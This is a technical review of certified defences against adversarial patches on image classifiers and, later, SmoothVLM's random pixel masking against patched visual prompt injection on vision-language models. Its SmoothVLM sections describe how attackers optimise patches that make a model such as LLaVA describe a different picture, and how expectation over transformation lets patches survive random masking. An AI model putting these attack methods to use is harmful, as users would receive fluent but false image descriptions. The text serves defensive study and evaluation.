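A mask this wide covers every patch that starts in one of the mask's first s columns. The next mask covers patches that start in the following s columns, so no starting column is missed. The same rule applies vertically.

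The defender chooses the number of masks, which determines their size. For a patch 32 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image, six masks in each direction must be 64 pixels wide and start every 33 pixels. This gives 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image. With only four masks in total, each would have to hide a third of the image.

### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, the base model labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, as they usually do for an image without a patch, PatchCleanser returns that label and stops.

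If the labels disagree, PatchCleanser goes one at a time through the copies whose label differs from the most common one. It adds each mask in the set to the copy in turn, as a second mask. If the copy's label never changes, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it rejects the copy and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a sticker makes the base model read a stop sign as "speed limit". Usually only one of the 36 masks covers the whole sticker, and the model labels the copy with that mask "stop sign". It labels 34 of the other copies "speed limit" and the last one, in which the mask hides half of the sticker, "yield". PatchCleanser rejects "yield" because the label changes when one of the second masks covers the whole sticker. In the "stop sign" copy, the first mask already hides the sticker, so a second mask only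 hides another part of an ordinary stop sign and the label stays the same. PatchCleanser therefore returns "stop sign", even though the model labelled most of the copies "speed limit".

### The proof

To certify a clean image, the defender applies every pair of masks to it, including each mask paired with itself, which is the same as a single mask. With 36 masks, this gives 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 masked copies. If the base model labels all of them correctly, no patch of the stated size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label.

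To prove this, let M be a mask that covers the patch. Any copy masked with M looks the same with and without the patch, so the base model labels it correctly. The first-round copies therefore can't all get the same wrong label, because the copy masked with M alone gets the right one. A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because M is among the second masks and adding it gives the right label.

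In the remaining case, PatchCleanser rejects every differing copy and returns the most common label. If this label were wrong, the copy with M would be one of the differing copies. All its second-round copies include M and have the right label, so PatchCleanser would have returned that label instead of rejecting the copy.

The proof holds whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows every mask. But the certificate is lost if any of the 666 labels is wrong.

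### Masks compared with a vote over strips

In PatchCleanser's first round, part of the patch is usually visible in 35 of the 36 copies, so the attacker would easily win a vote like the one over strips. The defence needs only one copy in which the patch is fully covered, because the second round can identify that copy.

The base model's task also differs between the two methods. With strips 19 pixels wide, the model sees about a twelfth of the picture in each copy, and the method tolerates errors on many of the copies. PatchCleanser's certificate requires the model to classify every copy correctly, but each copy shows at least five sixths of the picture.

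Unlike a vote over strips, PatchCleanser needs an estimate of the patch size beforehand, because its masks depend on it. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than estimated, but overestimating the size does less harm. When Xiang and colleagues built the masks for a patch with four times the real patch's area, clean accuracy hardly changed. Certified accuracy fell, but it stayed well above that of the defences available in 2021.

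### Results on ImageNet

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. The table shows Xiang and colleagues' results for three networks with 36 masks. ResMLP cuts the image into squares, as a ViT does, but uses no attention. The defended clean accuracy is for the 2% setting.

| Base model | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% patch | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
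| ViT-B | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

The ViT's additional training data explains little of its lead over strip smoothing. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *PatchCURE* that PatchCleanser reaches 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy with a ViT-B trained only on the standard ImageNet images.

PatchCleanser also handles much larger patches. It certified 46.1% of images against patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against patches 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

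The defender can add masks to cover patches of other shapes, or several patches at once, but this lowers certified accuracy considerably. Six mask shapes can cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for 1% squares to 49.8% for all such rectangles. Against two separate 1% squares, the defence has to hide two areas in each round, and the certificate must allow for four masks at once. The defence certified 45.8% of images in this case, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square.

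Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, optimising the patches against the undefended ViT. PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of the images correctly when the attack used 100 optimisation steps at one random position, and 69.9% when it used 200 steps at ten positions. The defence certified 63.6% of these images, so its worst-case accuracy on them lies between 63.6% and 69.9%. An attack aimed at PatchCleanser itself might lower the upper figure.

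Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified all the test images of hamsters but only 4% of the images of screens. Certified accuracy was generally lower for small objects, which a mask can hide completely.

### Traffic signs

A mask can also hide the one detail that distinguishes an object from others of its kind. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on 43 classes of German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They paired PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 and with a small five-layer convolutional network.

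The patch covers 2.4% of the pixels. For the ResNet-50, this is a 20 by 20 square on a 128 by 128 image. The defence uses 36 masks, each 38 pixels wide, and a new one starts every 19 pixels. For the small network, the images are 32 pixels wide, the patch is 5 pixels wide and the masks are 9 pixels wide. Saxena and colleagues calculated all 666 two-mask predictions for each image and used them for both the answer and the certificate.

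With normal training, the defence certified only 4.8% of the images for the ResNet-50 and 1.7% for the small network. When each mask was applied on its own, the small network misclassified about 3% of the images with masks at the border, and 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. At least one of these four masks appears in 138 of the 666 copies, and an error on any of those copies prevents a certificate.

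Speed-limit signs were the worst case. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit images got a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images that each had two masks from the defence's set of 36. They drew one mask from the full set with equal probability. They drew the other from the 16 inner masks half of the time and from the full set otherwise, which raised its chance of being an inner mask from 44% to 72%. The defence doesn't change, so the proof still holds.

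| Network | Training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | masked | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | masked | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

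For the ResNet-50, masked training raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered defended clean accuracy from 96.1% to 93.7%. The latter figure is 5.5 points below the clean accuracy of a normally trained network with no defence. With normal training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy even under attack, because the network misclassified many masked copies.

The results under attack are weak evidence because Saxena and colleagues optimised each patch for 100 steps at one random position, and against the undefended network rather than the defence. The undefended ResNet-50 still classified 76.6% of the images correctly. In Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a 100-step attack reduced the undefended ViT's accuracy to 1.7%. The 85.7% is therefore probably well above what the defence would achieve against a determined attacker, but the 60.0% doesn't depend on any attack.

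Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs. They tested only digital patches, not photographs of real stickers on signs. They also did not report a separate certified accuracy for speed limits after masked training. The retrained network may be using details near the edge of the sign or in the background, which may be less reliable on the road than in the dataset.

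The baseline is also a problem, because Saxena and colleagues label the normally trained version "original PatchCleanser", while Xiang and colleagues' default already includes masked training with Cutout, which hides two large squares at random positions in each training image. On photographs of house numbers, where small details also matter, Cutout raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saxena and colleagues mention Cutout but didn't test it on traffic signs. Their results show that some form of masked training is essential for signs, but not that training with the defence's own masks is better than Cutout.

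### Reducing the cost

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 17 milliseconds for the undefended ViT. Using four masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

These are averages for clean images, most of which need few second-round checks. In the worst case, PatchCleanser has to classify nearly all the two-mask copies. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative second round that needs fewer predictions and compares masks with different labels in pairs. The base model classifies a copy with both masks, and the defence keeps the mask whose label matches the result. If neither label matches, it drops the newly added mask. On an image that meets the two-mask condition, the mask that covers the patch is never dropped, so the certificate is the same. With 36 masks, this takes at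 most 71 predictions. Clean accuracy was lower, because a wrong label can more easily become the final prediction on images without a certificate.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes the second round. Its masks overlap so that k of them cover any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst-case computation grows with the square of that number.

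But CertMask also needs far more masks. If L is the width of the image, M the width of a mask, p the width of the patch and k = a × b, the number is

⌈aL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − p)⌉.

For the 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper uses masks 48 pixels wide with a = 3 and b = 2. This gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 copies, more than the 666 that PatchCleanser needs for a certificate with 36 masks.

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for this patch, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. However, their four theorems concern only how many masks cover the patch, and don't prove that the final rule returns the right label. For example, suppose six of the 1,176 copies hide the patch and the attacker controls the labels of the rest. If the attacker gives all 1,170 the same wrong label, the right class appears exactly six times and CertMask returns it. But if the attacker leaves one of them correct, the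 right class appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns the most common label, which is wrong. So 75.5% has not been shown to be a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

PatchCURE saves time by masking inside the network. Xiang and colleagues split a ViT into two parts. The first part runs once per image, and its attention works only within separate groups of tokens, so a patch can't affect the whole image. PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking then hide groups of the resulting features, and only the second part has to run again for each mask.

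The table shows their ImageNet results for the 2% patch, all measured on the same graphics card. In these versions of PatchCURE, each group is a vertical strip of the image, 32 pixels wide. The number of layers is how many of the 12 layers are in the first part.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, 12 layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
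| PatchCURE, 11 layers | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 0 layers | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, fast | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version is about as fast as the undefended network, but it loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy. It certifies more images than ECViT, the staged version of strip smoothing, which processed only about two images per second on this card.

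Moving the split forward recovers most of the clean accuracy but adds less than 4 points of certified accuracy. The groups limit this gain because a patch 32 pixels wide can overlap two of the seven strips, so a mask must hide at least 29% of the features. With groups of 32 by 32 pixels, a mask can be much smaller, and PatchCURE with no layers in the first part reached 61.6% certified accuracy. That version processed only two images per second, like PatchCleanser in its most robust setting.

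### Images that already carry a sticker

PatchCleanser's certificate applies only to an image known to be clean, which a deployed system can't assume. A large lead in a vote over strips doesn't have this limitation.

To certify an incoming image, the defender would have to replace the unknown true label with the base model's prediction for the unmasked image and check whether all two-mask copies agree with it. *MRCert* proves that this check always fails if a sticker has changed the prediction on an image that had a certificate when clean. The copy in which a mask covers the sticker still gets the original label, which differs from the changed prediction. PatchCleanser can still return the right answer but can't certify it.

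MRCert solves this by using up to four masks. If the two-mask copies don't all agree with the unmasked prediction, it looks for a mask after which adding any two more masks doesn't change the label, and returns that label. It certifies the answer if there is a mask after which adding any three more doesn't change the label. The extra masks are needed because the image may already contain one patch, and the guarantee has to hold if another is added.

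The paper compares masking with VOT, a smoothing defence, using the same type of ViT for all methods. The last two columns show the share of clean ImageNet pictures that would still get a certificate after any one-patch attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Certified after attack, 16 pixels | Certified after attack, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
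| VOT (smoothing) | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE (two masks) | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | 53.4% | impossible | impossible |
| MRCert (up to four masks) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% | 38.7% | 15.6% |

For ordinary certificates, PatchCURE beats smoothing by 10 points of clean accuracy and 12 to 13 points of certified accuracy. MRCert keeps the clean accuracy, but because its requirements are stricter, it certifies slightly fewer clean images than VOT against the larger patch. It still does better than VOT after an attack.

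In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet images, certifying some images meant recovering fewer correct labels. The 32-pixel patches fooled the undefended network every time. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% of the images but could certify none of them. MRCert certified 24.8% of the images but recovered the right label for only 49.0%.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

The certificates so far in this section are recovery certificates. A detection certificate guarantees only that the system raises an alarm whenever a patch causes a wrong label, and it needs just one round of masking. The system raises an alarm if any one-mask copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. An image gets a certificate if all its one-mask copies get the right label. If a patch then causes a wrong prediction, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label, which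 triggers the alarm.

With 36 masks, one-round detection requires 36 correct predictions instead of 666. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch, compared with 61.1% for recovery with PatchCleanser. But its clean accuracy was also 74.3%, more than 8 points below PatchCleanser's. Clean accuracy here counts only correct answers without an alarm. The certified figure is close to the 75.5% reported for CertMask, which also uses a single round. PatchCURE's fastest version certified 64.7% of images for detection, 20 points more than for recovery.

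One-round detection gives no guarantee for an image if the model misclassifies some of its masked copies even without an attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the base model reads correctly, but reads as 100 km/h in some of the masked copies. An attacker can put a patch in an area that one of these masks covers and make the model read 100 km/h wherever the patch is visible. The model also reads 100 km/h in the copy where the mask hides the patch, so the labels all agree and the detector raises no alarm.

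HiCert also uses the base model's confidence in each label. It raises an alarm if any masked copy's label differs from the prediction, or if any copy with the same label has a confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below τ.

The proof again uses the copy whose mask covers the patch, since the attacker can't change that copy's label or confidence. If the label is right, it differs from the attacker's wrong prediction, so HiCert raises an alarm. If the label is wrong, the confidence is below τ, so HiCert raises an alarm even if the label matches the prediction. On the 50 km/h sign, the attack therefore fails if the model's confidence was below τ for every masked copy that it labelled as 100.

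For the 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert reduced the gap between the base model's clean accuracy and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, from 9.1 with ViP, the best earlier detection method. The additional images it certifies have at least one masked copy with a different label, so they trigger an alarm even without an attack, and the system can't use its correct answers for them. HiCert guarantees that the alarm will still go off if a patch causes a wrong answer. A higher τ extends this guarantee to more images but also causes more false alarms, and at τ = 1 the system raises an alarm for every image.

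## Randomly masking pixels to protect vision-language models: SmoothVLM

The certified patch defences described so far hide the whole patch in at least some copies of the image. Sun and colleagues' 2024 paper on patched visual prompt injectors proposes SmoothVLM, which blackens only 5% to 20% of the pixels, so most of the patch stays visible in every copy. SmoothVLM relies on the observation that existing patches tuned to make a vision-language model write a particular text usually stop working when some of their pixels change.

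### The attack

The attacker pastes a patch of m by n pixels onto an image to make the model's answer match a text the attacker chose. In two of the paper's examples, the model described a man and a woman in bed after a patch was added to photographs of a parked SUV and of a dog with a frisbee. A user who sees only the answer gets a fluent description of a different picture. A filter for harmful text might not catch the answer, because it can be false without being harmful.

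Sun and colleagues optimise the patches with full access to the model, using two objectives. For the first, the attacker picks a target picture, such as one of a bomb or a gun, and adjusts the patch until the vectors the model computes for the patched image are close to those for the target. The language model receives only these vectors, so it answers as if it had been shown the target.

The second objective is to make the model produce a given text. The attacker collects examples of the desired output and adjusts the patch to raise the probability that the model generates them. This takes much longer because every optimisation step runs the language model as well as the image encoder.

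Both objectives come from earlier attacks that changed every pixel slightly. Sun and colleagues switched to patches because other researchers had shown that image-generating models can remove these changes, and because a patch is easier to use in the physical world.

### Changing some of the patch's pixels

The first experiment tested how fragile these patches are. Sun and colleagues prepared 300 attacked images on which LLaVA-1.5-13B gave the attacker's intended answer. They then altered q% of the pixels inside the patch, left the rest of the image alone, and checked whether the attack still worked. They altered the pixels in three ways:

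- Masking sets all three colour values of a pixel to zero, which makes it black.
- Swapping exchanges the red, green and blue values of a pixel at random.
- Replacing gives the pixel a random colour.

Masking was the most reliable of the three changes. With enough masked pixels, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 5%. Swapping is the mildest because it only reorders a pixel's colour values, which leaves a grey pixel unchanged.

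Five per cent of 300 images is 15, so sampling uncertainty alone means the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. The experiment also used the position of the patch, which a defender doesn't know.

The idea comes from a defence for text, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which counters attacks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request so that a chatbot complies with it. Some ways of randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a string reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

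### Why scattered changes can break a patch

Scattered masking affects nearly every token that the patch covers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, give LLaVA-1.5's input size as 336 by 336 pixels. The model cuts this image into 24 by 24 squares, or 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Each token therefore covers 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 in total. (Sun and colleagues state an input size of 224 by 224, but they also mention 576 tokens, which fits the larger size.)

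If each pixel has a 10% chance of being masked, a token keeps all its pixels with a probability of

0.9¹⁹⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in a billion. With 5% masking, the probability is still only about one in 23,000. A solid black square would have a very different effect. A square of 10 by 10 pixels covers about a tenth of a 32 by 32 patch but touches at most four tokens, while the patch itself touches between 9 and 16.

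The calculation shows that practically every token changes, but whether it changes enough to matter depends on how the model combines the pixel values. The first layer of a vision transformer computes each number in a token as a weighted sum of the pixel values in the square. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 196 pixels contributes 0.5 to one of these sums, for a total of 98. After 10% masking, the sum averages 88 and typically varies by about 2 from one random mask to the next.

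If half of the pixels instead contribute +11 each and the other half −10 each, the sum is still 98 and still averages 88 after masking, but it varies by about 44. Random masking therefore disrupts a pattern in which large contributions have to cancel precisely, but has little effect on a pattern that many pixels support equally.

Ordinary image content is often of the second kind, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. An attacker who optimises all the pixels of a patch together has no reason to avoid precise cancellation, unless the optimisation includes the masking.

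Sun and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on a vision-language model has to control a whole sequence of words, which the model predicts one at a time, while an attack on a classifier has to change only one decision. They say the attack that imitates another image must bring the distance between the two sets of 576 vectors below 0.4, which they consider far harder than changing the predicted class.

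The experiment shows that masking stopped these patches, but it doesn't test this explanation. Comparing short target texts with long ones would test it, as would masking comparable patches designed to attack a classifier. Patches against classifiers can also be fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted a patch tuned to a single image by one pixel, the classifier returned to its original label. The 300 patches may be fragile for the same reason, because their optimisation never included random changes.

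If the target is too precise to reach under masking, even a patch optimised to withstand masking should fail, as it did in Sun and colleagues' own test with EOT. If the original patches are overfitted to one exact set of pixels, a better attack could succeed.

### Masking the whole image and taking a vote

A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can mask pixels throughout the image. If the defence masks a share p of all pixels at random, it also masks about that share of the patch, wherever the patch lies. SmoothVLM then works as follows:

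1. It makes N copies of the image and masks a new random selection of pixels in each.
2. The vision-language model answers the user's prompt once for each copy.
3. A second language model, the judge, decides for each answer whether it means the same as the attacker's target text.
4. A majority vote decides whether the attack has succeeded.
5. SmoothVLM picks one of the answers that agree with the majority at random and returns it.

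For example, if eight of ten answers describe an SUV and two describe a couple in bed, the majority vote is that the attack failed, and the user gets one of the eight SUV descriptions. These descriptions can use different words because the vote is only on whether the attack succeeded.

The third step is a problem in practice because the judge needs the attacker's target text, which a real defender doesn't have. In *SmoothLLM*, the judge only checks whether an answer is objectionable, which doesn't require the target text. That check can't detect a false but harmless description.

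*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes SmoothVLM in a way that avoids the problem, because the judge needs no target text. In this description, the model answers for both the unaltered image and the altered copies, and the judge compares the answers and chooses one.

Sun and colleagues suggest GPT-4 as a possible judge but use Vicuna-30B, an open language model, in their main experiments. They use the same judge to decide the vote and to score whether an attack succeeded. If the judge misses a paraphrase of the target text, the defence may return that paraphrase and the evaluation will record a successful defence.

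### The formula for defence success

Sun and colleagues use the fragility of the patches to calculate how often the vote should succeed. They call a patch q-unstable with error ε if masking at least a share q of its pixels makes the attack fail with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This definition covers only masks inside the patch. Masking the rest of the image might help the attack a little, for instance by hiding part of the true content, so they assume it lowers the probability of failure by at most μ.

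Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one randomly masked copy. The patch has mn pixels, and K is the number of them that the mask hits. If each pixel has a probability p of being masked, K follows a binomial distribution. The attack should fail with a probability of at least 1 − ε − μ whenever K reaches the threshold, so

α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) · P(K ≥ ⌈qmn⌉).

This bound gives the defence no credit for copies below the threshold, although the attack may fail on many of those as well.

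The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the N copies. Writing C(N, t) for the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, the probability of success is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

*SmoothLLM* uses the same sum for text. The voting part is ordinary coin-toss arithmetic, with α as the probability of heads.

For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total), with q = 10%, ε + μ = 5% and N = 10, the threshold is 103 masked pixels. The results in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured. The last two columns differ in how they treat a five-to-five vote.

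| Share masked, p | Chance of at least 103 masked patch pixels | Lower bound on α | Lower bound on defence success, ties won | Lower bound on defence success, ties lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 54% | 30% |
| 12% | 97.7% | 92.8% | 99.998% | 99.96% |
| 15% | above 99.999% | 95.0% | 99.9997% | 99.994% |

With p = 10%, the mask hits 102.4 of the patch's pixels on average, just below the threshold. About half of the copies fall below it, and the formula counts these as successes for the attacker. With p = 15%, the average is 153.6 and almost every copy passes the threshold.

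More copies help only if the bound on α is above one half. With p = 10%, the bound is 47%, so raising N from 10 to 100 would lower the guaranteed success from 54% to about 28%.

This collapse at p = q comes from the sharp threshold and doesn't mean the defence suddenly stops working there. A patch that fails on 95% of masks with 103 hidden pixels will fail on nearly as many with 102. Suppose the same patch is 8%-unstable with a combined error of 10%. The threshold is then 82 pixels, and the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% at p = 10%, even though the assumed error has doubled. A defender should therefore measure attack success at several values of q and use the pair of q and ε that gives the best bound.

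### Ties

The paper treats ties in two different ways. The printed algorithm lets the attack win the vote if at least half of the answers match the target text, so a tie goes to the attacker. The formal definition requires more than half, so a tie goes to the defender, and the formula follows this definition.

All the values of N tested (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10) are even, so ties are always possible. How they are counted matters most when there are few copies. With N = 2 and α = 95%, the defence succeeds in 99.75% of cases if ties count as successes and in 90.25% if they count as failures. An odd number of copies would prevent ties.

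### Why the formula is not a certificate

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM a certifiable defence, but its guarantee holds only if a patch is q-unstable, a property they measured on patches they had made. The proof doesn't rule out an attacker finding a patch that isn't q-unstable, and the formula doesn't apply to such a patch. The certificates for strips and masks hold for every patch of the stated size, because they assume the attacker controls every copy in which the patch is visible.

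SmoothVLM can't use that kind of proof because part of the patch is visible in practically every copy, as with light masking in randomised ablation. With 15% masking, the probability that a mask hides all 1,024 of the patch's pixels is about 10⁻⁸⁴⁴. Seferis and colleagues prove a certificate for vision-language models that doesn't assume the attack is fragile, but it only covers changes up to a limited L2 norm, and that limit is far too small to cover a sticker.

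The measured 5% also differs from the ε in the formula. The 5% is the share of attacked images, across many patches, on which the attack still worked after masking, whereas ε is the probability that one given patch survives a random mask. The two agree only if all patches are about equally likely to survive.

If each of the 300 patches survives 5% of all masks, a vote among ten copies stops almost every attack. But if 15 patches survive every mask and the other 285 survive none, the average is also 5%, and the vote fails on the same 15 images however many copies the defender uses. Testing each patch with many different masks would distinguish these cases.

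The proof also assumes that masking a pixel always changes it. But masking sets a pixel to zero, so it has no effect on a pixel that is already black. If 30% of a patch is black, masking 15% of its pixels changes only about 10.5% of them. Levine and Feizi's encoding for hidden pixels, which no real colour can produce, would avoid this problem, but a model has to learn that encoding in training.

Robey and colleagues are more cautious about the corresponding assumption for text. They call it a simplifying assumption and use it to study how the number of copies and the amount of change affect the defence. Their version is also stricter, since it requires the attack to always fail once k or more characters have changed.

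Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that strict assumption on two language models with 7 billion parameters each and found that it rarely holds. Attack success declined roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters and levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

According to this curve, about 4% of the attacks still work after six characters are changed, and just over 1% work however many are changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow an error ε, as Sun and colleagues had done for images, and get a formula of the same form. For this attack, they choose k = 6 and ε = 5%. A second attack was more robust and would need a larger k for the same ε.

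The two parameters describe a particular attack on a particular model, so a defender has to measure them again when the attack or the model changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. The formula is therefore useful for choosing N and p against known attacks, but it gives no lower bound on accuracy against unknown ones.

### Measured attack success

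In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues applied the full defence to 300 attacked images, for both types of attack and with 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the pixels altered. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, another open vision-language model.

Altering more pixels and using more copies each reduced attack success. It was clearly highest with 5% of the pixels altered, especially with few copies, but even then additional copies reduced it substantially. Swapping colour values again worked worse than masking or replacing pixels. With ten copies, the attack success rate was consistently below 5%, and with enough masking it was close to zero. In the same settings, the defence reduced attack success less on MiniGPT-4 than on LLaVA-1.5.

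The measurements at p = 5% show that the formula is conservative. If a patch is unstable only at q = 10% or more, the formula guarantees nothing at p = 5%, yet the defence worked fairly well there. At heavier masking, the formula can predict stronger protection than the tests can confirm. At p = 15% with ten copies, it predicts that fewer than one attack in 100,000 will succeed, but a test on 300 images can't confirm a rate that low. Even if all 300 attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%.

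Sun and colleagues also tested two patches on the same image, again with 300 examples. For all three kinds of change, attack success fell as the number of copies increased. The paper says that altering more pixels led to "higher" attack success but presents this as evidence that larger changes protect better, so "higher" should probably be "lower".

A second patch is less of a problem for this method than for strip smoothing, where two well-separated patches can touch twice as many strips as one. Random masking masks about the same share of each patch, however many there are and wherever they lie. The formula can treat two patches as one patch with more pixels if the pair is as fragile as a single patch.

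### Recovering what the image shows

An answer that doesn't match the attacker's text can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore also compare SmoothVLM's answer for the attacked image with the model's answer for the original image. They use Vicuna-30B to judge whether the two answers agree. The distortion rate is the share of cases in which they don't.

The defence recovered the content of the original image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, depending on the setting. In the worst case, almost a third of the answers did not match the original description. The attack success rate was at most 5%, so most of these answers contained neither the attacker's text nor a correct description. On MiniGPT-4, the distortion rate was much higher than the attack success rate when few pixels were masked and few copies were used.

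Heavier masking improved recovery in these experiments, even though the model saw less of the image. At 5%, masking was often enough to prevent the attacker's exact message, but the patch still distorted the description. Between 5% and 20%, the benefit of weakening the patch further apparently outweighed the loss of pixels. Recovery must eventually get worse, since a completely black image has no content to recover, but the tests stopped at 20%.

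Using more masked copies also improved recovery. Extra copies make the vote more likely to reject the attacker's text, which must happen before the defence can return a description of the real image. They don't give the model a clearer view, because the final answer still comes from a single masked copy.

Two descriptions can agree overall even when some details are wrong. The model originally described the SUV as parked in a parking lot with two other cars. After the attack and the defence, it described a Mercedes on a street with two people nearby, but also said there were no other vehicles or pedestrians in the immediate area. The main object is correct, but a user who asked about the other cars would get a wrong answer. The defended description of the dog still included the frisbee and the grass, and the main change was that the dog was standing instead of running.

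These recovery figures all come from attacked images, so they don't measure accuracy on clean ones. On an image without a patch, SmoothVLM would normally return the answer for one randomly masked copy. Any loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well the model describes a picture with up to a fifth of its pixels missing, which the paper doesn't report separately. For the text defence, Robey and colleagues report a modest but noticeable loss of performance on four language benchmarks.

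### Run time

The defence took less than a minute per image with ten copies and Vicuna-30B as the judge. Optimising one patch with the faster attack took about 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. Sun and colleagues conclude that their defence is more than 30 times faster than the attack.

That comparison is a poor guide to who has the advantage, because the attacker optimises a patch once, before using it, while the defender has to run the model ten times and judge ten answers for every image, including those without a patch. A delay of up to a minute may be acceptable for checking a single document but not for controlling a robot. Running the copies in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

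SmoothVLM uses 10 to 20 copies per image. Sun and colleagues also describe this as a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency over the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, but Cohen and colleagues needed that many to issue a certificate, which SmoothVLM doesn't do. For predictions alone, they used 100.

Kadvil and colleagues object that most images in normal use contain no attack, so producing and judging an answer for every altered copy of them is unnecessary. Their own defence, VALD, starts with a check that takes less computation. It alters the image in ten ways, including pixel masking, blurring and cropping, and runs only the image encoder on the results. If the encoder's output vectors stay similar on average, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the ordinary answer.

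VALD sets the threshold so that about 95% of clean images pass this first check and skip the remaining steps. For the rest, it generates an answer for each altered copy and compares the answers, which clears about another 1% of clean images. If the answers differ too much, a stronger language model combines their shared details into one description. SmoothVLM instead returns one of the existing answers, including any mistakes in it.

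A check of this kind could greatly reduce the computation SmoothVLM needs on ordinary images, but it would also give the attacker another target, because a patch that keeps the vectors similar under all ten changes would bypass the vote. Kadvil and colleagues developed and tested VALD against subtle adversarial changes spread over the image, so their results don't measure how often a patch would pass the check.

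### Limits that Sun and colleagues state

Sun and colleagues designed SmoothVLM to defend against adversarial patches. They state that it remains vulnerable to attacks that change every pixel slightly, because adaptive attacks of that type are extremely hard to tackle. They also warn that it may fail against stronger attacks outside their threat model, and describe the work as an initial step towards certified robustness for vision-language models.

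## How random masking fares against later attacks and attackers who plan for it

SmoothVLM relies on the fragility of existing patches, whose makers did not expect their pixels to be masked. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and can design the patch to account for the masking. The certificates for strips and masks also hold against adaptive attacks, but SmoothVLM has no such proof, so its resistance has to be tested by experiment.

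### Averaging over the random changes

A patch that works under one random mask may fail under the next. An attacker can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch's average effect over many random masks. The same method was used to make the first printed patches. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used it against defences that change their input at random.

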